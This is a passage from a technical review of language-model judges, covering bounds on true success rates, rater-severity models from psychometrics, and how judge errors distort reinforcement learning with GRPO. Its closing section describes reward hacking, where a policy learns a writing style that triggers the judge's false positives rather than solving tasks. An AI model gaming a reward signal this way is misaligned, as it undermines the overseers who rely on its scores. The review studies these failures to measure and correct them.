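The range becomes informative once the evaluator has outside evidence that a judge's TPR is at least some value and its FPR is at most another. The judge must accept at least the minimum TPR × the true success rate, which limits how high the success rate can be. And even if the judge accepts every success, it can't accept more than the maximum share of failures, which limits how low the success rate can be:

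- highest success rate = judged rate / minimum TPR
- lowest success rate = (judged rate − maximum FPR) / (1 − maximum FPR)

For the running example's judge, with a minimum TPR of 0.90, a maximum FPR of 0.30 and a judged rate of 54%, the range is 34% to 60%. It is wide because the TPR could be higher and the FPR lower than these limits. If the evaluator knew that the TPR was between 0.85 and 0.95 and the FPR between 0.25 and 0.35, the range would be 32% to 48%.

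With several judges, the evaluator can calculate a range for each and keep only the values that fall in every range. If there are none, at least one of the stated limits must be wrong, but overlap doesn't show that the limits are right.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tested this on 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which experts considered toxic. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.

| Verdicts kept | Range | Range allowing for uncertainty in the judges' error rates |
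|---|---|---|
| Each judge's verdict | 50–71% | 47–74% |
| Only the number of votes | 35–73% | 31–79% |

Keeping only vote counts made the range much wider, because an accurate judge's vote then counted the same as a poor judge's. Evaluators should therefore record which judge gave each verdict. But extra judges didn't narrow the range here, because GPT-4 alone determined both ends.

The error rates came from expert labels on the same 1,000 responses. Those labels alone would estimate the toxic share to within about 3 percentage points, which is far more precise than any of these ranges. The method would therefore be useful mainly for new, unlabeled data, and only if the limits still held there.

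#### Setting the limits from a small audit

The constrained method of Shen and colleagues, described earlier, sets the limits using a small number of human labels on the runs being scored. Suppose an audit of 50 runs finds that the judge accepted 18 of 20 successes and 9 of 30 failures. The method's default 75% intervals then put the TPR between about 0.78 and 0.94 and the FPR between about 0.22 and 0.41.

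With a judged rate of 54%, these limits alone would leave a range of about 25% to 57%. The method narrows this range by also using the audit's success rate, and reports the value within the limits that best fits all the data.

The limits are deliberately tight, so they sometimes exclude the true error rates. If the limits are fixed at wrong values, scoring more runs does not remove the bias, so with enough runs an estimate without limits becomes more accurate. When most runs succeed, a mistake in the FNR causes more bias than an equal mistake in the FPR.

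#### When a range is narrow enough

Suppose a judge is guaranteed to be right at least a fraction *a* of the time on successes, and likewise on failures. The range of possible true success rates then has width (1 − *a*) / *a*, unless it is cut off at 0% or 100%.

| Minimum accuracy on successes and failures | Width of range |
|---|---|
| 70% | 43 points |
| 80% | 25 points |
| 90% | 11 points |
| 95% | 5 points |

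None of the agent judges in the earlier table of error rates reached 90% on both sensitivity and specificity. The GPT-4o judge for web tasks came closest. If its error rates are assumed to be no higher than those measured, a judged success rate of 32% puts the true rate between 22% and 39%. Experts put it at about 27%.

Whether the range is narrow enough depends on the decision. If the limits apply to this agent, a team can tell from the range whether the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time, but not whether it succeeds at least 30% of the time. The range is also too wide for choosing between two agents a few points apart, since their ranges would almost entirely overlap.

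## Treating judges as examiners: rater models from psychometrics

Exam boards rarely have an answer key for an essay, and they divide the marking among examiners who differ in severity. A mark depends on the candidate's ability, the task's difficulty and the examiner's severity. Psychometricians separate these influences with a statistical model that evaluators can also use for language-model judges.

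Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, extended the work of the statistician Georg Rasch to cover examiners. For a yes-or-no verdict, their many-facet Rasch model is:

log-odds of acceptance = ability − difficulty − severity

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, measured in logits. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance of acceptance, and 1 means 73%. So if one judge accepts 73% of an agent's runs, a judge that is one logit more severe accepts 50%.

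Linacre and colleagues applied the model to an exam in preparing tissue samples, in which three of 15 judges marked each candidate. One candidate scored 25 out of 45 and another scored 33, but the model estimated their abilities to be almost equal because the lower scorer had stricter judges.

### Comparing agents scored by different judges

Suppose a strict judge accepts 45% of agent A's runs and a lenient judge accepts 60% of agent B's, on equally difficult tasks. To link the two scores, both judges also read the same 200 runs by a third agent. The strict judge accepts 100 of them and the lenient judge accepts 146.

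1. On the shared runs, the log-odds are 0 for the strict judge and 0.99 for the lenient one, so the strict judge is 0.99 logits more severe.
2. The log-odds are −0.20 for agent A and 0.41 for agent B.
3. The strict judge would have given agent B a log-odds of 0.41 − 0.99 = −0.58, which is an acceptance rate of 36%.

Agent A is therefore 9 points ahead by the strict judge's standard, although its raw score was 15 points lower. The lead is uncertain because it is only 0.38 logits, and 200 shared runs are enough to estimate the difference in severity only to within about 0.3 or 0.4 logits.

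Scores from groups that share no runs or agents can't be compared. *Judging Plans and Facets* explains that an analyst could raise every estimate in one group by the same amount without changing how well the model fits.

Exam boards need this model because one examiner can't mark every script, whereas a language-model judge can often score every agent. If every judge does so, a judge's overall severity affects all the agents and can't favor one of them. The model is more useful when some judges can't score every agent, for example when a company has withdrawn the judge that scored the older agents.

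### Severity is relative to the other judges

In *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity on Examination Scores*, the severity of 18 judges ranged from −1.19 to 1.08 logits, even after three hours of training. Candidates of equal estimated ability received raw scores from 56 to 64 out of 75. Analysts usually set the panel's average severity to zero, so these estimates measure how strict each judge is relative to the others, but not whether the panel as a whole is too strict or too lenient.

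If every judge on a panel is one logit too lenient, the panel's verdicts look the same as those of an unbiased panel scoring agents that are one logit more able. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases without trusted labels for some runs. The evaluator can include those labels in the model as the verdicts of an extra judge whose severity is fixed at zero.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) similarly placed nine language models on a scale based on hate-speech ratings by more than 11,000 people. All nine flagged comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. Setting the models' average severity to zero instead would have made some of them look reluctant to flag comments.

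### When one severity figure is not enough

The model assumes that a judge is equally strict with every agent. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the model also assumes every judge tends to give better candidates higher marks. A judge with a small J fits the model badly. The table compares the judge from the running example with one that has GPT-5 mini's error rates on τ-bench (a TPR of 0.81 and an FPR of 0.57).

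| Agent's true success rate | Example's judge accepts | GPT-5 mini accepts | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 59% | +0.96 |
| 90% | 84% | 79% | −0.36 |

GPT-5 mini is more lenient than the other judge on the weak agent and stricter on the strong agent, even though each judge's error rates are the same for both agents. A single severity figure cannot describe this difference. According to the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), ability estimates are independent of the choice of judges only when the data fit the model well enough.

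A judge may also favor a particular agent. The model can allow for this with an extra term for each pair of judge and agent:

log-odds of acceptance = ability − difficulty − severity − interaction

With five judges and ten agents, the basic model has only four free severities to estimate, because the five must average zero. The interactions add 36 more unknowns, each estimated mainly from one judge's verdicts on one agent. If those verdicts cover 100 tasks and the judge accepts about half, random error alone can move the acceptance rate by about 10 percentage points either way.

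*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding tasks makes each judge's favoritism toward particular agents easier to measure, but only adding judges can average it out of a score. Averaging fails if the judges all favor the same agent, because the model then includes their shared preference in its estimate of that agent's ability.

Human ratings can reveal a preference that the models share. Using up to 5,990 comments, Sachdeva and Boudol estimated 126 interactions between the nine models and 14 groups that the comments targeted, and 82 were statistically significant. For example, every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its overall severity predicted, a pattern that would have been invisible without the human scale.

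Evidence that judges favor related models is weaker. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) estimated that GPT-4 favored chatbot answers from its own provider's models by 0.411 logits, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 60%. But they gave no confidence interval, and their correction raised those models' scores, when removing favoritism should have lowered them.

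### Severity, halo and version changes in essay marking

The most detailed audit of language models as examiners used essays rather than agent runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports the results of a study whose main hypotheses and analyses Sunkavalli fixed before collecting data. Twelve judges marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national exam, three times each, and eleven of the judges also marked 1,400 English essays.

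On the Brazilian exam's 1,000-point scale, the judges' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human marks (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet every judge's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a judge by correlation would not have revealed the difference in severity. On the English essays, the judges varied in severity 8 to 15 times as much as trained human markers did.

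Correcting for average severity helped but left many errors. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After Sunkavalli adjusted its marks using 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The human marks came from practice websites and may contain errors.

Severity also depended on the task and the rubric. Asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones changed some judges' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks. Severity measured on one benchmark may therefore not apply to another. The order of questions in the prompt can matter too. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to flag comments. For the most affected model, the change was equivalent to the probability of flagging a comment falling from 50% to 35%.

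The **halo effect** occurs when an examiner's overall impression influences marks that should be separate, such as those for grammar and argument. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the effect was at least as strong in the judges as in trained people. A later check, in which judges and people marked the same essays on the same criteria, found no evidence that it was stronger in the judges, so the question remains open. Asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the effect in six cheaper models. Separate calls might also help judges that score an agent's tool use and final answer together, but the study did not test this.

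**Version changes.** Replacing a judge with a newer version changed its severity in all five cases tested:

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see marks fall by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before. Having the old and new versions mark the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

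Yes-or-no verdicts carry less information than marks out of 1,000. Suppose a new judge changes the old judge's verdict from reject to accept on 12.5% of all runs, and from accept to reject on 2.5%. An evaluator would need about 110 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point rise in the judged success rate.

### Which errors matter for a ranking

A judge that takes ten points off every agent's score doesn't change the agents' ranking. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes relative error, which can change a ranking, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect all scores equally. Low relative error is enough for a leaderboard but not for a reported success rate, which needs low absolute error.

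Sunkavalli's variance estimates show how different designs affect absolute error. One reading by a randomly chosen judge has a typical error of 98 points relative to the average of many such judges. Three readings by the same judge reduce this to 92 points, and one reading by each of three judges reduces it to 57. None of these designs removes the severity the judges share, so even the average of all twelve would still be about 88 points below the human marks.

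The available comparisons on agent runs fit this distinction. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemini model judged the same 2,070 runs. Their average scores for each agent configuration correlated at 0.95 to 0.99, but the choice of judge had a larger effect on the absolute scores.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compared a judge's scores with those of three psychologists on 100 agent runs. The judge gave the same score as the psychologists on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. When they disagreed, the judge most often gave full credit for a criterion that the psychologists considered only partly met.

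### Reliability is not accuracy

In psychometrics, reliability is how consistently a test distinguishes between the people or answers it scores. A reliability figure can mostly reflect the answers, even when it looks like a measure of the judge.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrated this with short science answers built from prepared sentences, so the correct verdicts were known exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each answer against a list of ten points, and 180 of its 210 responses were usable. Zhu then calculated a common reliability coefficient, KR-20, which is high when answers that contain one point tend to contain the others too:

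KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

Here K is the number of points on the list and p is the share of answers that contain a given point. With the correct labels, p was about 0.55 for each point and the total scores had a variance of 4.67. The coefficient is therefore about 10/9 × (1 − 2.47 / 4.67) = 0.52.

The exact values were 0.5231 for the correct labels and 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts. A judge that never made a mistake would therefore also have produced a value of 0.52, so that value is not evidence of a poor judge. This judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

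The match was partly a coincidence. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in certain answers, which raised it again. The broader problem is that KR-20 is calculated without checking verdicts against the truth. In simulations that held the judge's overall error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were of similar quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely.

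Similarly, a judge would tend to look more reliable on a mixture of very weak and very strong agents than on several similar ones, even if its error rates were the same. This makes a fixed pass mark for reliability misleading. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value for a related measure and takes lower values as a sign of "fundamental model limitations". Zhu objects that this measure also depends on how much the scored samples vary.

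Consistency over repeated readings doesn't establish accuracy either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B did so 92.3% of the time, but Llama's scores were further from people's. A judge can also be stable because it overlooks important differences. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that highly stable judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit should not matter, but only 0.319 for changing it when an edit should matter.

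A panel of language models can be reliable and still judge by a different standard than people do. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared 17 small language models with eight people who rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The models were more reliable as a panel (0.948, against 0.859 for the people), partly because a larger panel averages out more noise. But the two panels' estimates of summary quality correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the comparison included only the seven largest models and the three human experts.

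## Random judge errors in reinforcement learning

When developers train an agent with reinforcement learning, they can use the judge's verdict on each attempt as its reward, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns these rewards into changes to the policy in four steps:

1. The policy attempts the same task several times, for example eight.
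2. The judge gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number is the attempt's advantage.
4. The trainer adjusts the policy so that attempts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages become less likely.

If all the attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

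Most of the rewards can go to failures. Suppose the policy solves a task 20% of the time and the judge from the running example scores 100 attempts. It accepts 18 of the 20 successes and 24 of the 80 failures, so 57% of the accepted attempts are failures. Training can still improve the policy, because each success is three times as likely to earn a reward as each failure.

### Why J scales the average update

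Assume that the judge's errors depend only on whether an attempt succeeded. Every success then has a 90% chance of acceptance and every failure a 30% chance, whatever the task or the answer. If truth is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the average reward is:

average reward = FPR + J × truth

This is the equation for the judged success rate applied to a single attempt. Across all attempts at the task, the average reward is FPR + J × true rate. Subtracting this group average leaves:

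J × (truth − true rate)

The FPR cancels because it raises the expected reward of every attempt by the same amount. In the example, the values are:

| | Perfect judge | Example's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Average for a success, minus group average | +0.80 | +0.48 |
| Average for a failure, minus group average | −0.20 | −0.12 |

Both values for the example's judge are 0.60 times those for the perfect judge, so the average update is smaller but points in the right direction. If J were negative, the average update would point in the wrong direction.

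Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the full scale of the update is:

J × (standard deviation of true rewards / standard deviation of judged rewards)

In the example, this is 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.49 = 0.49. The factor depends on how often the policy solves the task. For large groups, the example's judge gives:

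| True success rate on the task | Size of average update, compared with a perfect judge |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 49% |
| 99% | 19% |

Random judge errors do the most damage on tasks that the policy almost never or almost always solves. With a perfect judge, nearly all rewards on such a task are the same, so their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the rare success or failure. Judge errors make the standard deviation larger, so the rare outcome no longer stands out.

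Individual updates can be wrong even when the average update is right. All eight attempts fail in about 17% of groups. With a perfect judge, these groups would produce no update. The example's judge accepts at least one failure in 94% of them, and the trainer then reinforces whichever failures the judge accepted. These mistaken updates cancel out only over many groups.

### Slower learning or a worse result

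If random errors only shrink the average update, more training should make up for them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for a simplified model of GRPO. For a single task with failure rate f, the change at each step is:

change in f = −learning rate × (J / standard deviation of judged rewards) × f² × (1 − f)²

When J is above zero, the failure rate keeps falling toward zero, provided the policy sometimes succeeds at the start. When J is zero, the failure rate doesn't change on average, and when J is negative, the success rate collapses. Noise with a positive J therefore affects the speed of learning but not its final result. According to Rad and colleagues, a judge with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

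That rule is too simple late in training. Without false negatives, the remaining failure rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/steps², so halving it takes about 1.4 times as many total steps. With false negatives, it falls in proportion to 1/steps, so halving it takes twice as many.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They randomly flipped unit test results and trained the model five times in each condition, for 1,410 steps. It solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training.

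| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The results change direction near J = 0, as predicted. Training ended while the noisy runs were still behind, so the results don't show that those runs would have caught up. The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues think this may be partly because responses cut off at the length limit received no reward, which added false negatives and lowered J further.

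#### The compute–supervision study

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested whether extra compute closes the gap between training with noisy and clean rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. They flipped correct and incorrect rewards at rates from 0% to 50%, and increased compute by raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 16 and 32. More attempts improved accuracy at every noise level but did not close the gap.

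For the larger model, they summarized the final accuracy with a fitted curve:

accuracy = 0.508 + 0.565 × FPR + 0.577 × FNR − 0.936 × FPR² − 1.052 × FNR² − 1.978 × FPR × FNR + 0.034 × log₂(attempts)

Each doubling of attempts per problem adds 3.4 percentage points. If both error rates are 40%, the predicted loss is about 18 points, which would take more than five doublings to recover. If both are 30%, the predicted loss is about 1.4 points, less than the gain from one doubling. In another experiment, training with 64 attempts per problem and 30% errors of both kinds beat training with 4 attempts and perfect rewards. Extra attempts can therefore compensate for a moderately noisy judge, but this takes much more compute, which would also improve results with a clean judge.

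The paper also concludes that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but its curve gives little support for this. The curve predicts that accuracy would be about 3 points higher than with a perfect judge at an FNR of 50% and no false positives, and about 5 points higher at an FPR of 50% and no false negatives. Neither gain is very plausible, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each setting only once.

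Other evidence on which kind of error does more harm is mixed. In the Python experiment, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. One possible reason is that a judge with many false negatives accepts few attempts at a hard task, so the standard deviation of the rewards is small and GRPO gives each acceptance more weight. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on coding tasks with 25 combinations of error rates, including ten pairs in which the two rates were swapped. The peak result was lower with more false positives in six pairs, lower with more false negatives in three, and tied in one. Most of these were single runs, and the paper warns against concluding from them that one kind of error is generally worse.

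#### What reconciles the results

Rad and colleagues' theoretical prediction is about the number of training steps, but in their compute study Mitsuhashi and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem and went through the problems once. More attempts make each update less random, but J still shrinks the update's average size. Training for longer might have narrowed the gap, although in preliminary runs the training reward leveled off well before the end of the first pass.

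Many trainers also add a KL penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Training then settles where any further gain in reward would be cancelled by the added penalty. A noisy judge weakens the reward signal, so the policy ends closer to where it started, however long it trains. Rad and colleagues also derive this result, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final success rate is strictly lower than with a perfect judge.

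The loss depends on the penalty's weight. In El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, with a weight of 1, a policy that starts at 20% would end at 68% with a perfect judge and 46% with the example's judge. With the weight of 0.01 that Mitsuhashi and colleagues used, it would end near 100% with either judge. The formula is idealized, but it suggests that the penalty was not the main cause of the gap in their study.

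The effect of judge errors also depends on the model and the training settings. El Mansouri and colleagues found that, with a fixed amount of training, an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.4 (J = 0.3) lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 0.2. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that these runs didn't use clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noisy judging by about 6 points.

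Some models also improve for reasons unrelated to the judge. The survey reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on one math benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, although theory predicts no learning from random rewards (J = 0). *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, 2025) notes that such rewards often fail to help Llama and OLMo models. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that Qwen models had already seen the benchmark's problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the literature may make noisy rewards look safer than they are.

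### Correcting the reward

A trainer who knows the judge's error rates can adjust the rewards to compensate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the judge as a noisy channel between the true reward and the one the trainer sees, and proposes two corrections.

The backward correction replaces each reward with (reward − FPR) / J, the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to one attempt. In the example, an accepted attempt gets (1 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 1.17 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.30) / 0.60 = −0.50. The corrected reward averages 0.90 × 1.17 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 1 for an attempt that truly succeeded and 0.30 × 1.17 − 0.70 × 0.50 = 0 for one that truly failed, which are the true rewards.

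The forward correction needs only the FNR and is meant to recover the direction of the true update, not its size. For yes-or-no rewards, the trainer can apply it by weighting accepted attempts by FNR and rejected attempts by FNR − 1.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Average for a success | Average for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Backward correction | 1.17 | −0.50 | 1 | 0 |
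| Forward correction | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.60 |

With the forward weights, successes have no effect on average, and the policy learns by moving away from failures. The forward correction doesn't divide by J, so it avoids the backward correction's main weakness, which is that rewards become very large when J is small. For a judge with GPT-6 Sol's error rates on τ-bench, where J was 0.14, the backward correction would turn an acceptance into a reward of 6.6, so a single mistaken verdict could dominate an update.

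#### Why GRPO cancels a correction made too early

Suppose the judge accepts three of eight attempts. The raw rewards average 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.484, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = 1.29. The backward correction changes the reward for an accepted attempt to 1.17, the average to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.807, but the advantage is still (1.17 − 0.125) / 0.807 = 1.29.

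Subtracting the average also removes any constant that a correction adds to every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive number that it multiplies them all by. The trainer therefore has to apply such a correction after this normalization, as Cai and colleagues do, or change the normalization.

El Mansouri and colleagues change the step. Their first version uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their second version keeps the division but uses an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. It starts with the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the part that comes from judge errors:

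true variance = corrected variance − [rate × FNR × (1 − FNR) + (1 − rate) × FPR × (1 − FPR)] / J²

Here, rate is the average corrected reward. In the example, the formula gives 0.677 − (0.018 + 0.168) / 0.36 = 0.16, the correct value for a task with a 20% success rate.

The variance estimate is unreliable in small groups. If the judge accepts only one or two of eight attempts, which happens in about a quarter of groups here, the estimate is negative. The method then substitutes a small positive number, and dividing by its square root can make the update very large.

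Neither version identifies which accepted attempts failed. With Dr. GRPO and one pair of error rates for all tasks, the correction divides every advantage by J. In the example, that multiplies the reward's part of the update by 1.67, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty. A trainer could choose those settings without measuring any error rates.

### Results with injected errors

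El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped correct rewards at random, so the assumptions held exactly and the error rates were known. The table shows some of their results for Dr. GRPO.

| Policy | Problems | FPR | FNR | Perfect rewards | Noisy rewards | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 0.1 | 0.2 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 0.4 | 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
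| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 0.1 | 0.2 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 0.4 | 0.5 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 0.3 | 0.4 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The correction helped in every case but usually recovered only part of the loss. In one case, the corrected policy did better than the one trained on perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may prevent overfitting. The model may instead have learned better with larger updates, in which case a higher learning rate would also have improved the run with perfect rewards.

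Cai and colleagues' forward correction also produced a large gain when simulated false negatives depended on the answer's format. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it.

### Results with real verifiers

El Mansouri and colleagues then replaced the flipped rewards with reward models, which are language models trained to score answers. They converted the scores to yes-or-no verdicts and measured their error rates on separate examples. The last two rows are for APPS, a set of programming problems, and the others are for GSM8K.

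| Policy | Reward model | FPR | FNR | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 0.02 | 0.39 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 | 0.32 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 0.02 | 0.39 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 | 0.32 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

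The smaller gains could be due to chance. In a separate test with ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues applied the backward correction before the usual normalization. As shown above, this should change nothing by their own algebra, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. They read the drop as evidence that the correction fails without the variance adjustment, but it could instead be random variation between runs. If so, that variation can reach nearly 4 points, which is more than the full method's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same test.

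Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' corrections improved on an ordinary rule-based checker by 1.2 to 2.8 points. There was less to correct, because such a checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers on one math benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers.

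*TinyV* also uses a small language model to recheck rejected answers, but does so to restore rewards that the checker wrongly withheld. Unlike a formula, the recheck changes which attempts the trainer reinforces. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6% longer. They note that the study didn't report how often the recheck accepts wrong answers.

### What the corrections assume

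A small mistake in estimating the judge's error rates matters less in training than in a corrected score. With Dr. GRPO, an error in the FPR cancels out unless it changes the estimate of J, and an error in J only makes every update somewhat too large or too small. For the example's judge, about 320 labeled successes and 320 labeled failures would be enough to estimate J to within 10%.

Those labels should come from the policy's own attempts. El Mansouri and colleagues created their failures by changing numbers in correct math answers and adding bugs to correct programs. Such errors may be easier for a reward model to detect than a policy's natural mistakes, in which case the 2% FPR for AceMath-7B is too low.

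The error rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that had no reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The study didn't involve training, but Li's coding results showed the same increase in false positives among stronger agents. If a trainer measures J only at the start, that value could therefore be much too high by the end.

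GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so even when the judge's error rates differ between tasks, the average update still points the right way on every task where J is positive. But the policy will learn faster on some tasks than on others, and a single correction applied to all tasks can't fix that. On tasks where J is negative, the update points the wrong way and the correction makes it larger.

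The errors must also not depend on the answer. If the judge accepts each failed attempt with 30% probability, the average failure loses 0.12, as in the first table. If it instead always accepts one kind of failure, and that kind makes up 30% of failures, each of those attempts gains 0.58. This is more than the average success gains, so the policy can learn to produce that kind of failure.

Real errors often break these assumptions. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a faulty test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time, so its errors don't average out over repeated attempts. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the failures of rule-based checkers had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight attempts, although some of that correlation may reflect how hard the problems were.

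The experiments above used math answers and short programs rather than agent tasks. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the verifiers used for agents, but no studies that trained agents with them and measured the effect of the verifiers' errors.

#### When wrong labels match the policy's mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a kind of error that the corrections don't cover. Earlier work had reported that models learned almost as well from entirely wrong reference answers as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang tried to build such a data set from a model's mistakes, 16.4% of the answers were correct.

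Zhu and Kang found that, after they removed the correct answers, training on wrong labels left the model 8–10% less accurate than training on clean labels. Improved versions of GRPO did no better than the basic version. Cai and colleagues' forward correction also failed, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

For example, suppose the policy solves a problem 20% of the time and makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, and the answer key makes the same mistake. The checker rejects every correct attempt and accepts every attempt with the mistake. On this problem, the TPR is 0, the FPR is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 and J is −0.375. After the trainer subtracts the group average, attempts with the mistake get +0.70 and correct attempts get −0.30.

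If most of the other labels are right, J is still positive overall. With J at 0.60, a backward correction would raise the reward for the mistake to +1.17 and lower the reward for the correct answer to −0.50. The forward correction wouldn't help either, because it weights accepted attempts more than rejected ones.

Zhu and Kang found that human labeling errors did similar damage in a data set for turning questions into database queries. Training on the original labels gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on corrected ones. Of the methods Gupta and Joshi surveyed, only rechecking the labels fixed this kind of error.

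## False positives that a policy learns to produce

An exploitable false positive is a judge error triggered by a feature of the output, such as a phrase or a writing style, that a policy can learn to produce during training. A fixed correction cannot handle these errors, because their rates change as the policy's outputs change.

Suppose the judge from the running example scores a policy that succeeds on 20% of its attempts. The judge accepts 90% of failures written in a certain style, but the policy rarely uses that style at first, so the overall FPR is 0.30 and the average reward is 0.42. Failures in that style and real successes both receive an average reward of 0.90, which is 0.48 above the group average. Training therefore makes both more likely, and the style may be much easier to learn than the task.

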